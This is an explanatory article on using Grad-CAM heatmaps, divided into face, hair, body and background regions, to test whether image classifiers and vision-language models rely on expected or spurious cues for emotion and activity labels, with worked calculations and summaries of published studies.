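# Testing whether an image classifier looks at the face or the body: Grad-CAM scores by image region

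## What the test asks of an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph a label, such as "happy" or "sports", from a fixed list. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, estimates which parts of the photograph raised the classifier's score for that label. To test a classifier, researchers divide the photograph into face, hair, body and background, measure how strongly Grad-CAM marks each region, and compare the result with where the evidence for the label should be.

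A classifier might correctly label a photograph of a long-haired woman smiling in a garden as "happy" because of her smile. It might also do so because of her long hair, if most of the happy people in the training photographs were women, or because of the garden, if people in those photographs smiled mostly outdoors. The smile is the expected cue, the visual evidence the label should be based on. The hair and the garden are spurious cues, which predict the label in the data but are not what the label means. A classifier receives every pixel at once, so asking whether it "looks at" the face is shorthand for asking whether the pixels there affected the score.

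### From pixels to a class score

Grad-CAM's inventors designed it for convolutional neural networks, long the standard kind of image classifier. A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. The first layer slides a set of small filters, each a block of weights, over this grid. At every position, a filter multiplies the pixel values beneath it by its weights and adds up the products. The sum is large where the pixels match the filter's pattern, such as an edge between dark and light. The sums from one filter form a feature map, a grid with one value per image location that records the responses of one internal detector, or channel. The second layer slides its own filters over the first layer's feature maps, and each later layer does the same with the maps from the layer before it. Later detectors therefore respond to larger and more complicated patterns,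 such as an eye or a wheel, while the grid usually gets coarser.

The last layers combine the final feature maps into one number per label, called the class score or logit. A standard formula then turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to one. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights to make the correct label more probable on a large set of labelled photographs. Ordinary training does not specify which pixels the network should use.

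A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Its layers then mix these lists, so each patch can take in information from any other. Arranging the lists in the patches' original positions gives grids that can serve as feature maps. The mixing makes these maps harder to interpret, since the numbers at a patch over the mouth may also carry information about the garden.

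A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It usually combines a vision transformer with a language model, which generates the answer one word (or piece of a word) at a time and scores every candidate at each step. The label is a word that the model generates, so the region test uses that word's score in place of the class score. Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) apply the test this way in *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, with image patches that form a 24 × 24 grid. The score also depends on the wording of the question and the words already generated, and a map of the image can't show how much they contribute.

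### Why accuracy does not answer the question

The usual measure of a classifier is its accuracy, the fraction of test photographs it labels correctly. The test photographs are not used in training, but they normally come from the same collection as the training photographs, so a cue that predicts the label in the training set also predicts it in the test set.

A classifier can rely on a spurious cue and still score high accuracy on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. *ExMap* (2024) reports that only 1,387 of the 24,267 blond people in the training set are men, and that 180 of the 19,962 portraits in the test set show blond men. A classifier that answered "blond" for every blond woman and no one else would misclassify all 180 of those portraits but still be 99.1% accurate on the test set.

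Training tends to push networks toward such rules, and *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains why. Once the spurious cue fits most of the examples confidently, the training error on them levels off, so further training does little to teach the network the expected cue. The network instead memorises the few exceptions. It often works on similar data but can fail badly when the data shift even slightly.

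*Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a convolutional network trained to detect smiling in CelebA portraits, and a way of altering features such as beards, make-up and hair length while keeping the expression broadly constant. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* (2021), removing a beard or adding lipstick made the network more likely to predict a smile. The 2021 paper also examines whether human annotators label the same expression differently on men and women. Where they do, the test labels contain the bias too, and a model that reproduces it scores higher on accuracy.

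In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) define a feature as spurious for a task if changing it never changes the correct label but can move the class score by more than a set threshold. Using generated images that vary one feature at a time, they found spurious features in highly accurate models. The convolutional networks tended to rely on local cues, such as traits that often occur together, and the transformers on global ones, such as the surroundings.

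Changing the mix of images in a test set can expose the problem. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) measured how often captioning models, which write a sentence describing an image, got a person's gender wrong. The average error was 7.7% on the usual test images and 12.1% on a set rebalanced for gender and context. Vision-language models have the same weakness. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 misleading cues from real questions, including an umbrella that leads a model to answer "rainy" when the sky is visibly sunny. GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, answered 82.7% of ordinary questions correctly but only 47.0% of questions about synthetic images containing such a cue. Guessing would give 40.7% on the synthetic images. The gap overstates the everyday risk, because Yang and colleagues started from GPT-4o's errors and kept the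 most harmful cues. Someone must already suspect a particular cue to build such a test, but a map of what the model used might reveal one that nobody had thought of.

### From class activation mapping to Grad-CAM

Such a map, called a heatmap, is a grid of non-negative values, one per image location, that are high where the image content raised the class score for one label. Software usually stretches the grid to the size of the photograph and overlays it in colour. One older method makes the map by covering the image one patch at a time and recording how far the score falls, which requires a fresh run of the network for every patch.

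Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, found a way to get the map from a single run. They called it class activation mapping, or CAM, and published it at a conference in 2016. It needs a network with a very simple ending, which averages each final feature map over all locations, multiplies each average by a learned weight for the label, and adds up the products. The order of these steps makes no difference to the total, so one can apply the weights first:

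class score = Σₖ wₖ × average(Aₖ) = average over locations of Σₖ wₖAₖ

Here Aₖ is the k-th feature map and wₖ is its weight for the label. Before averaging, the sum on the right has a value at each location, and this grid of values is the class activation map.

Suppose a network has two feature maps, each 2 × 2. The first responds to upturned mouths and has 8 in the top left cell and 0 elsewhere. The second responds to foliage and has 4 in both right-hand cells and 0 elsewhere. Both maps average 2. If the weights for "happy" are 3 for mouths and 1 for foliage, the class score is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. Adding the maps with the same weights gives a class activation map with 24 in the top left cell, 4 in each right-hand cell and 0 in the remaining one. These values also average 8, and the mouth's cell contributes 24 of their sum of 32, or three quarters of the score.

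The maps could show more than where objects were. In photographs of people brushing their teeth or cutting trees, they highlighted the toothbrush and the chainsaw but not the people. But most networks of the time lacked the simple ending, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers and retrain, which usually lowered accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points.

*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2017) removed that requirement by using gradients in place of the learned weights. The gradients measure how much the class score would change if the values in a feature map changed slightly. They can be computed for any convolutional network without redesigning or retraining it, and for networks with the simple ending, the resulting weights match CAM's. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the label remains. The method also works with scores other than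 those for a classifier's labels, such as the score of a word in a caption or of an answer to a question, so it can be applied to models that produce text.

A class activation map splits the class score exactly, as in the example with the mouth and the foliage. Grad-CAM works on more networks, but when a network has several further layers after the feature maps, it replaces those layers with a linear approximation, so its values may not add up to the score. The grid is also coarse, 14 × 14 for VGG, a common network of the period, so a single cell on a portrait may cover the mouth and part of the beard.

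### "Women also Snowboard"

Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Women also Snowboard*, combined Grad-CAM with outlines of people to test whether a captioning model was "right for the right reasons". A model that writes "man" under every picture of a snowboarder will often be correct, since most snowboarders in its training data are men, but the snowboard is no evidence of anyone's gender. They argued that the model should rely on the person's appearance instead.

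The photographs came from MSCOCO, a large public collection with five human-written captions per image and an outline around each person. An image counted as "woman" if at least one caption contained that word and none contained "man", and the reverse for "man". This gave about three "man" images for every "woman" image. A second test set had 500 images of each.

The researchers compared their own model, Equalizer, with a baseline, an existing captioning model given further training on these images. Equalizer's training adds two penalties. The first penalises any difference between the probabilities of "man" and "woman" when the person is painted over with the image's average colour. The second uses the intact image and penalises the model for giving the wrong gender word a high probability relative to the right one.

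The region test in *Women also Snowboard* computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the word "man" or "woman" in the human-written caption, stretches it to the size of the image, and finds its hottest point. The point counts as a hit if it falls inside the person's outline. The paper repeats the test with maps made by blanking out the image one block at a time. The conference version reports the following results, in per cent.

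| | Wrong gender word, 3:1 test set | Wrong gender word, balanced test set | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, blanked blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | – | – | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Baseline | 12.83 | 19.30 | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Baseline, equal numbers of women and men in training | 12.85 | 18.30 | 35.8 | 45.3 |
| Equalizer | 7.02 | 8.10 | 47.5 | 53.7 |

The baseline's hottest point fell on the person more often than a random point would, though in well under half of the images. Equalizer did better and made far fewer errors, especially on the balanced set, which fits the idea that the baseline had relied on context. Even so, Equalizer's hottest Grad-CAM point missed the person more than half the time. Some of those misses may be due to the map's coarse 8 × 8 grid. The image was 299 pixels wide, so each cell covered about 37 pixels, more than a small figure in the distance. The model trained on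 equal numbers of women and men scored slightly worse than the baseline when the maps came from Grad-CAM but slightly better when they came from blanking out blocks of the image, so a difference of one or two points on this test is weak evidence about a model.

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, later noted that the test checks only the gender word in a caption. They hid the gender words and measured how much better a second program could guess the gender from a model's captions than from human ones. A score of zero means that the model adds no bias. Equalizer scored 11.8 and its baseline 7.2. Equalizer chose the gender word more accurately than the baseline but used more stereotyped language around it. In two other captioning models, much of the bias remained after they masked both the person and the object most associated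 with gender. They attributed the remaining bias to the language side of the model, which a heatmap of the image does not show.

### Three links between the model and the conclusion

A region score supports a statement such as "the model used the smile" only if three assumptions hold. The heatmap must mark what the model actually used, the region score must accurately reflect the heatmap, and the region must stand for the expected cue. Any one of these can fail while the other two hold.

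In the garden photograph, the heatmap might have high values over the mouth even though painting out the mouth leaves the class score unchanged. The region score would then match the heatmap, and the face does contain the smile, but it would be false to conclude that the classifier relies on the smile, because the heatmap would have marked pixels that don't affect the class score.

The heatmap might also be accurate but the summary poor. For example, one cell over the mouth might have a value of 10 while forty cells across the garden have a value of 9. A rule that considers only the hottest point, as "Women also Snowboard" does, would credit the face, although nearly all the heat is in the garden. Averaging over each region avoids that mistake, but the average depends on where someone drew the region's border.

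The third link can break even when both the map and the score are sound. A smile detector that responds to lipstick or the lack of a beard can get a high face score from the wrong feature. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their Equalizer model could rely on clothing such as dresses, which lies inside the person's outline but may be an inappropriate cue for some uses. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) uses a different attribution method to score regions for a classifier that separates AI-generated "gay" and "straight" faces, and finds that skin and hair contribute most. "Skin" could mean complexion, make-up, stubble or the lighting, and the region score doesn't distinguish between them. Some spurious cues have no region of their own. Gender in the CelebA portraits is one, since a model has to infer it from many small features, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,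 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out. Those features can lie in the hair as well as the face, so a model that predicts the label "blond" would be expected to get a high hair score whether it uses hair colour or uses hair length as a sign of gender.

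## Deciding in advance which regions a label should depend on

A region score counts for or against a classifier only when compared with a prediction of which regions contain the evidence for the label. Researchers need to write that prediction down before they see the heatmaps, because people can find a plausible explanation for almost any heatmap afterwards. For example, they could explain high values for "sports" over the face by saying the model used the athlete's strained expression, or high values over the grass by saying it recognised a playing field.

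In *EmoCAM*, Doulfoukar, Mertens and Vennekens (2024) ran Grad-CAM on EmoNet, a convolutional network that assigns emotion labels to images, and recorded which kinds of object lay in the areas it highlighted most strongly. They judged the associations after seeing them. Sports equipment with "excitement" and food with "craving" seemed logical to them, while they took furniture with "interest" and plants with "surprise" as possible signs of spurious associations. They also pasted a rugby ball over one person's head in a photograph that EmoNet had labelled "joy" with a probability of 92.9%. The top label changed to "excitement", at 66.1%, and they presented this as a way to fool the network. They therefore treated the link between sports equipment and excitement as sensible in the heatmaps but as a weakness in the altered photograph.

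The same difficulty arises with actions. Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016), in *Action Classification via Concepts and Attributes*, built a classifier that first detects objects in a photograph and then infers the action from them. For "holding an umbrella", the objects with the most weight included rain and a handbag. They called rain meaningful and the handbag a sign of bias in the data, and the training photographs did show many people carrying both an umbrella and a handbag. But people also hold umbrellas on dry days, so rain is no more part of the action than a handbag is, even though its link to umbrellas is easier to explain. Yang and colleagues counted the reverse association, from an umbrella to the answer "rainy", as a misleading cue.

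### The usual hypothesis

Dogan and colleagues hypothesize, as most people would, that the heatmap for an emotion should have high values on the face, which provides the main evidence. For an activity, the main evidence is often in the body and background, since arms and hands may show that someone is helping, and a playing field or equipment is evidence of sport. Hair is not evidence for either kind of label. Their abstract gives the background as an example of a spurious region, but under this hypothesis it can be spurious only for emotions.

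The study tested the hypothesis on two emotions, happiness and anger, and two activities, sports and caring. Earlier research had found gender stereotypes about all four. For example, people associate happiness and caring with women and sports with men. Since hair can indicate gender, a high hair score could mean that the classifier is using gender to predict the label.

However, one rule for all emotions and another for all activities are too coarse, so the prediction has to be made separately for each label. PHASE, one of the two image collections in the study, also has the activity labels "eating" and "personal care". Much of the evidence for eating is at the mouth, and in a photograph of someone brushing their hair, the hair is part of the activity.

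### Emotion in the face, the body and the scene

The case for reading emotion from the face goes back to Charles Darwin, who treated facial expressions as an adaptation for communication. The psychologist Paul Ekman later argued from cross-cultural research that some expressions are universally recognisable. *From seeing to showing* lists happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise among the basic emotions in this theory. RAF-DB, the other collection that Dogan and colleagues used, has these six labels plus "neutral".

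According to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*, jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude appear to have no distinctive facial expression, so recognising them may depend on context. Pride and shame have a bodily expression but not a facial one, so a classifier's Grad-CAM values for "proud" should be high over the body.

Even the basic emotions differ in how reliably they show on the face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. One group of participants rated how strongly each scenario evoked 13 emotions, and the researchers coded the actors' facial movements. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific facial configurations. A second group rated the photographs with and without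 the scenarios, and their judgements depended on the scenarios. Actors' poses may differ from spontaneous expressions, but the study supports a firmer prediction that the label should depend on the face for "happy" than for "angry".

The best-known evidence against relying on the face alone comes from *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions, Discriminate Between Intense Positive and Negative Emotions* (Aviezer, Trope and Todorov, 2012). The study used photographs of people at emotional peaks, including professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point (UNSW, 2012). Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) describes the four experiments. In the first, three groups of 15 people saw only the face, only the body, or both. Those who saw only the face did no better than chance at telling good outcomes from bad, while the other two groups were far more accurate.

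When the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, or the reverse, participants usually reported the emotion that matched the body. They did not realise how much they depended on the body. Of those who saw both face and body, 53% said they had relied on the face. In a separate group that only heard the pictures described, 80% said they would use the face alone, 20% said the face and body together, and nobody chose the body alone.

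The finding about bodies has held up better than the study as a whole. FORRT's atlas of replication attempts lists two for *Body Cues, Not Facial Expressions*. Camerer and colleagues successfully repeated the comparison between winning and losing bodies in 2018. *I react to bodies but not faces* (Pillaud, Chassaing-Monjou and Cottin, 2026) extended the original to other tasks in five experiments, and the atlas records the outcome as mixed. The original result also concerns extreme moments, so it is a reason to expect high body scores for a screaming tennis champion but gives little evidence about a person smiling in a garden.

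People can also read emotion from the scene. In *Integration of affective cues in context-rich and dynamic scenes varies across individuals*, Ortega, Murai and Whitney (2025) had 593 people rate how pleasant or unpleasant, and how calm or excited, a particular character felt across 4,057 still frames from 34 video clips. Some saw the full frame, some only the character, and some only the surrounding scene. Ratings from the scene alone correlated with full-frame ratings at 0.742 (1 would be perfect agreement), ratings from the character alone at 0.790, and a simple average of the two at 0.895. The scene was therefore almost as informative as the character, and it added information the character did not provide.

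Ortega and colleagues kept the face and body together, so we can't tell from their figures how much each contributed. They also used other viewers' judgements as the standard, and those viewers may have been wrong about what the character felt. This matters less for testing a classifier, because training labels are usually viewers' judgements too. If annotators labelled a man with a blank expression "sad" because he was at a funeral, a model that uses the coffin to predict "sad" has learned to apply the label as the annotators did.

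Classifiers can also use the body. In *Medical Face Masks and Emotion Recognition from the Body*, Kegkeroglou, Filntisis and Maragos (2023) drew medical masks over the faces in 1,102 videos of 63 children. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The mask lowered the best score from 0.770 to 0.741 when the input was cropped to the face, but only from 0.761 to 0.759 when the whole body was in view. The body apparently made up for most of what the mask hid, although the eyes and eyebrows remained visible. Without a mask, the face alone did slightly better than the full-body crop, so the face was a good source of evidence but not the only one.

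It helps to distinguish an expected region, where high Grad-CAM values should appear, from a permitted region, where high values are not evidence against the model. For most photographs of happy people, the face is the expected region and the body is a permitted one. Whether the background is permitted depends on whether the annotators could see it.

### When the setting is evidence for an activity

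Most research on how models recognise activities uses video. In *Human Action Recognition without Human* (2016), He, Shirakabe and colleagues blacked out the middle of every frame in UCF101, a collection of YouTube videos of 101 activities, mainly sports and playing musical instruments. A network trained on the intact videos named the right activity in 47.42% of the blacked-out videos, compared with 84.30% of the intact ones and about 1% for guessing. With only the middle visible, it was right 56.91% of the time. The black area stayed in one place while people moved, and in 1,114 of the 3,783 test videos it hid the person only partly, so visible arms and legs may account for some of the 47%.

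Choi, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Why Can't I Dance in the Mall?*, argue that a network trained on existing video collections inevitably learns the link between scenes and activities and uses it instead of the cues that distinguish the activities. What it learns may then transfer poorly to new activities or tasks. To counter this, they added two training penalties, one for internal features that reveal the type of scene and one for confident answers when the person is masked out.

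The setting is still a reasonable source of evidence, since people use it too. Aglinskas and Anzellotti (2025), in *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks*, compared 28 people with several networks on 50 activities. They made one version of each video with the surroundings blacked out and another with the person removed and the gap filled in. People and networks chose from the same five answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

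| | Whole frame | Body only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.4 | 93.9 | 76.3 |
| Standard network | 52.5 | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Network with separate body and background streams | 66.3 | 62.5 | 42.5 |

People did well from the background alone but better from the body alone. The standard network did better from the background and fell to chance when it had only the body. The black surroundings, which were absent from its training data, may partly explain this drop. The two-stream network was trained on body-only frames and scored 62.5%, which shows that the body held useful information that the standard network had failed to learn.

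Putting a person in front of the wrong background avoids the problem of black frames. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested models on videos that show a person doing one activity against the background of another, such as eating ice cream on a basketball court. A standard video classifier gave the person's activity 11.7% of the time and the background's activity 26.2% of the time. The figures were 4.3% and 15.1% for CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which was given only the middle frame. They were 45.7% and 48.4% for InternVL3-78B, a large vision-language model that chose from five answers. Larger versions of InternVL3 named the person's activity more often but chose the background's activity about as often as smaller ones. With more frames, the model chose the person's activity more often and the background's less often. A photograph has no motion,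 so a still-image classifier has less evidence from the body and may rely more on the setting.

The effect varied with the background. CLIP labeled 89.1% of the videos that showed someone doing something else in front of a weather studio as "presenting weather forecast". It never labeled a video "playing clarinet" when only the background came from a clarinet video, presumably because people play the clarinet in many places. A high background score is therefore more worrying for a label with one typical setting than for a label with many.

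*Seeing Beyond the Scene* also reports results for a classifier that received only the cut-out person. This classifier gave the background's activity in 2.1% of the mismatched videos, down from 23.4%, but its accuracy on ordinary videos fell from 49.9% to 23.5%. The lost accuracy could have come from real evidence in the background, shortcuts, or both, because either would help on ordinary videos.

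To decide whether a label should depend on the setting, one can apply Chen, Weissl and Stocco's definition of a spurious feature by imagining a different setting and asking whether the correct label would change. A person playing the violin on a baseball field is still playing the violin, so the field is not evidence for or against "playing violin". But the setting can help determine whether the broad label "sports" is correct, because a person running on a track is doing sport, while the same person running beside a departing bus probably isn't.

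Researchers can actually change the background in computer-generated videos while keeping the motion the same. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) rendered the same motions in an autumn park, a grey city square and a bright stadium. The park consistently biased models towards a few labels, such as "golf", whatever the person was doing, so it was acting as a shortcut.

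Objects near the person can belong to the setting or to the activity. *Human-AI Divergence in Ego-centric Action Recognition under Spatial and Spatiotemporal Manipulations* (2026) describes a case from a test on first-person videos in which the model failed when 96% of the contextual objects disappeared from view, although people could still identify the action. Other objects are part of what the label means, as a racket is for tennis. With only four regions, a racket held away from the body counts as background, along with the grass and the spectators, so a background score can't distinguish the equipment from the scenery.

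### What the annotators saw

The region a label should depend on can differ between datasets, even when the label is the same word. RAF-DB consists of face images from the internet, labelled for facial expression. A "happy" label there means that the face looks happy, and the annotators could see little else, so the face is the expected region almost by definition. Dogan and colleagues did not score the body on RAF-DB because the close-ups don't show it in full.

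PHASE adds labels to photographs from Google Conceptual Captions, a large collection of captioned web images. The labels cover activity, emotion and perceived age, gender and ethnicity. The photographs show everyday scenes, so an annotator could have chosen "happy" because of a smile, raised arms or a birthday cake. If Grad-CAM scores are high over the cake, the model might be using the same evidence as the annotator. High scores over whatever background is visible in RAF-DB images would be much harder to justify.

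Doulfoukar and colleagues ran EmoNet on FindingEmo, a collection of 25,869 images. Every image shows several people, and the label gives the dominant emotion in the whole picture. When one person is laughing and three are crying, the laughing face is a poor guide to the label.

EmoNet's own labels have yet another meaning, because its 137,482 training images were labelled with the emotion that they evoke in the viewer. A photograph of a snake could therefore be labelled "fear" without showing a frightened person, and food is an obvious cue for "craving". Doulfoukar and colleagues found that the human face was the most important kind of object for every EmoNet label except where clothing ranked higher. They called this focus on people encouraging because it matches how people recognise emotions in others, which is a different task from predicting what a viewer will feel. A high face score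 might still be appropriate, since a smiling face can make viewers happy, but the psychology of facial expressions doesn't establish that the score should be high.

With a vision-language model, the wording of the question also affects what the label means. Dogan and colleagues told their model to focus "only on the expressions and emotions of the person or people shown". That instruction gives more reason to expect the model to use the face and less reason to let it use the background, even on PHASE. But the PHASE annotators may have used the whole scene, so a model could match their labels better by ignoring the instruction than by following it. In *Seeing Beyond the Scene*, telling GPT-4o mini to consider only the person reduced the share of answers that matched the wrong background by 4.75 percentage points.

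### Predictions that can fail

Some predictions allow so many regions that almost any model would pass. With four regions (face, hair, body and background), an even heatmap gives each a region share of 25%. If the body and background both count as correct for an activity, the even heatmap has 50% of its region share in correct regions. If the face also counts, on the grounds that athletes look strained and carers look kind, the figure rises to 75%, and only a high hair score could count against the model.

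Adding the two expected regions together can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a model's shares for "sports" are 60% for the background, 10% for the body, 15% for the face and 15% for the hair. The body and background together have 70%, well above the even map's 50%, so the prediction seems to succeed even though the body has less than half of what an even map would give it. A network like the standard one that Aglinskas and Anzellotti tested might produce this pattern, because it could recognise some activities from the background but none from the body. A separate prediction for the body would have revealed the fault.

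For emotions, having a single expected region makes the prediction stricter, but "elevated" still needs a numerical threshold based on the regions in each dataset. On PHASE, an even map gives the face 25%, so a face share of 30% is above it. On RAF-DB, which has only face, hair and background, an even map gives the face 33.3%, so the same share is below it.

We can also predict how the scores should differ between labels. If the model uses facial expressions for "happy" and bodies for "sports", the face share should be higher for "happy" than for "sports", and the body share lower. An even map would show no difference between the labels. This comparison works best on similar photographs, because portraits and photographs of football matches differ in much more than their labels.

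The following table applies these points to whole-scene photographs like those in PHASE, divided into four regions. The entry for "happy" is based on evidence that happiness has a fairly reliable facial expression. The evidence for anger is weaker, so the face and body are counted together, and either a scowl or a clenched fist can support the label. For "sports" and "caring", the body has to pass on its own. Both labels may also depend on the background, since it may contain equipment, a playing field or the person receiving care. Of these two labels, only "caring" may depend on the face, because a gentle expression might be evidence, although the same pixels also show age and gender. The limits apply to average region shares over many photographs. They are minimum requirements, since a score just above that of an even map could easily be due to chance.

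| Label | Expected region | Permitted region | Result that would count against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Face | Body; background if annotators saw the whole scene | Face at or below 25%, or hair above face |
| Angry | Face and body together | Background if annotators saw the whole scene | Face and body together at or below 50%, or hair above both |
| Sports | Body | Background | Body at or below 25%, however high the background; or face or hair above body |
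| Caring | Body, especially arms and hands | Background and face | Body at or below 25%, or hair above body |

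## Computing the Grad-CAM heatmap

After writing down the expected regions, researchers compute a heatmap for each photograph. This takes one run of the network forward, from the pixels to the class score, and a partial run backward, from the class score to the feature maps of one layer. Selvaraju and colleagues define the calculation, which has six steps:

1. Run the photograph through the network and keep the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. Call the k-th map Aₖ and its value in row i and column j Aₖ(i, j).
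2. Choose a label and take its class score, y.
3. Compute the gradient of the class score, ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j), for every value in every map, treating the layer's other values as fixed.
4. Average the gradients over each map: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). Here Z is the number of locations in the map, and αₖ is the map's channel weight.
5. Multiply each map by its channel weight, add the maps together location by location, and replace negative totals with zero: L(i, j) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(i, j)). ReLU, the rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. L is the heatmap.
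6. Enlarge L to the size of the photograph.

The channel weight measures how much a map's pattern counts towards the label. Each map has only one weight, so its pattern counts equally wherever it occurs. This can make the heatmap highlight the wrong regions. A variant called HiResCAM avoids this problem by not averaging the gradients.

### A worked example

Suppose a network ends in global average pooling, as class activation mapping requires. It has two final feature maps on a 2 × 2 grid, with the face in the top left cell, the hair in the top right, the body in the bottom left and the background in the bottom right. The final weights on the two maps are 2 and −1 for "happy", and 0 and 2 for "sports".

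| | Face | Hair | Body | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second feature map | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| "Happy" before ReLU | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| "Happy" heatmap | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Sports" heatmap | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Both feature maps average 1, so the class score for "happy" is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. If the face value in the first map rose from 3 to 4, the map's average would rise by 0.25 and the score by 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. Raising any other cell in that map by 1 would have the same effect, so the map's channel weight is 0.5. The second map's channel weight is −1/4 = −0.25. The weighted sum for the face is 0.5 × 3 − 0.25 × 0 = 1.5. The sums for the other cells are calculated the same way.

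For "sports", the class score is 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 2 and the channel weights are 0 and 0.5. All the heat is therefore on the body and background. Since 2 is more than 1, the network labels the photograph "sports".

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, derive that in this kind of network each gradient equals the final weight divided by the number of cells. Class activation mapping uses the undivided weights, so its values here would be four times as large. The pattern would be the same, and scaling both maps to the same maximum removes the difference.

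The ReLU has discarded the evidence against "happy". The four values add up to the class score of 1 before the ReLU and to 2 after it. The "sports" heatmap also adds up to 2, although the score for "sports" is twice the score for "happy". The background's −0.75 was larger in size than the hair's 0.5, but the heatmap gives the hair some heat and the background none. If the second feature map had 0 in the background cell, the score for "happy" would rise to 1.75. A zero in a heatmap can therefore mean that a place had no effect or that it counted against the label.

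Selvaraju and colleagues reasoned that negative values probably belong to other labels. Without the ReLU, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the labelled object and located it less well. But evidence against a label also matters when testing what a classifier used. To include it, one can keep the values from before the ReLU, or compute a second heatmap for the negative of the class score. For "happy", the second heatmap would be (0, 0, 0.25, 0.75).

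### Choosing the score and the label

Selvaraju and colleagues, like Draelos and Carin, differentiate the class score and not the probability. The two can give quite different heatmaps, because a label's probability also depends on the scores of its competitors. With only two labels, "happy" and "surprised", the gradient of the probability p of "happy" is

∂p/∂Aₖ(i, j) = p(1 − p) × (∂y_happy/∂Aₖ(i, j) − ∂y_surprised/∂Aₖ(i, j))

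Suppose the final weights for "surprised" are 2 and 0. The first feature map, which covers the face and hair, then has a weight of 2 for both labels. It raises both scores equally, so it doesn't affect which label the classifier picks. The heatmap for the class score of "happy" still has most of its heat on the face, while the heatmap for its probability is blank.

A heatmap computed from the class score doesn't change when someone adds a label to the list. The class score's gradient also doesn't shrink just because the network is confident, whereas the gradient of the probability p includes the factor p(1 − p), which is only about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. But a high face value for "happy" doesn't show that the face made the network choose "happy" over "surprised". To find out what led to that choice, one can differentiate the difference between the two class scores.

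The choice of label matters most when the classifier is wrong. If annotators labelled the photograph in the worked example "happy", the heatmap for the true label highlights the face and hair, while the heatmap for the predicted label highlights the body and background. The predicted label's heatmap explains the network's answer, and the true label's heatmap locates any evidence for the correct answer, even though another label scored higher. Burns and colleagues used the true gender word in "Women also Snowboard", while Dogan and colleagues used the label their model generated. The two heatmaps are the same when the classifier is correct, so it makes sense to score correct and incorrect answers separately.

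### Classifiers that answer yes or no

Many face classifiers answer a question such as whether the person is smiling with a single output, z, which is positive for yes and negative for no. Differentiating z finds the evidence for yes even when the answer is no. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (Zhang, Bieri and Günther, 2024) therefore differentiates the absolute value, |z|, which changes the sign of the channel weights only when the answer is no.

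Suppose the "happy" score in the worked example is such an output, and the second feature map is three times as strong, at (0, 0, 3, 9). Then z = 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1, so the answer is "no". The usual calculation still gives (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0), which puts all the heat on the face and hair. Reversing the signs gives channel weights of −0.5 and 0.25 and a heatmap of (0, 0, 0.75, 2.25), which shows where the evidence for "no" is.

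Zhang and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts 40 attributes of the people in CelebA portraits, using 10,458 frontal faces. For each attribute, they marked the cells where the evidence should be, such as the eyes for glasses, and measured the heat share inside them. They compared a network trained the ordinary way with one trained with extra weight on the rarer answer. The table shows some of the average heat shares, in per cent, by the network's answer. The marked areas differ in size, so comparisons between rows mean little.

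| Attribute | Portraits that have it | Ordinary training: yes | Ordinary training: no | Weighted training: yes | Weighted training: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 48.0 | 55.6 | 54.7 | 55.4 | 65.1 |
| Wearing earrings | 18.7 | 70.1 | 12.6 | 68.6 | 40.3 |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5 | 71.0 | 0.1 | 77.0 | 57.1 |
| No beard | 83.4 | 18.1 | 52.7 | 73.2 | 52.7 |

After ordinary training, when the attribute was unbalanced, the heat for the more common answer largely missed the expected cells. Many of these heatmaps were blank or hot only in the corners. Yet the network was very accurate on common answers, and it wrongly predicted glasses for only 0.2% of the people without them.

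Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the constant that the network adds to z regardless of what the photograph contains. If the constant is negative enough, the network outputs "no glasses" by default, and only a "glasses" output requires evidence from the photograph. The constant has no location in the image, so a heatmap can't show it. They think the network also learned to use the corners, which contain nothing relevant, as a second constant.

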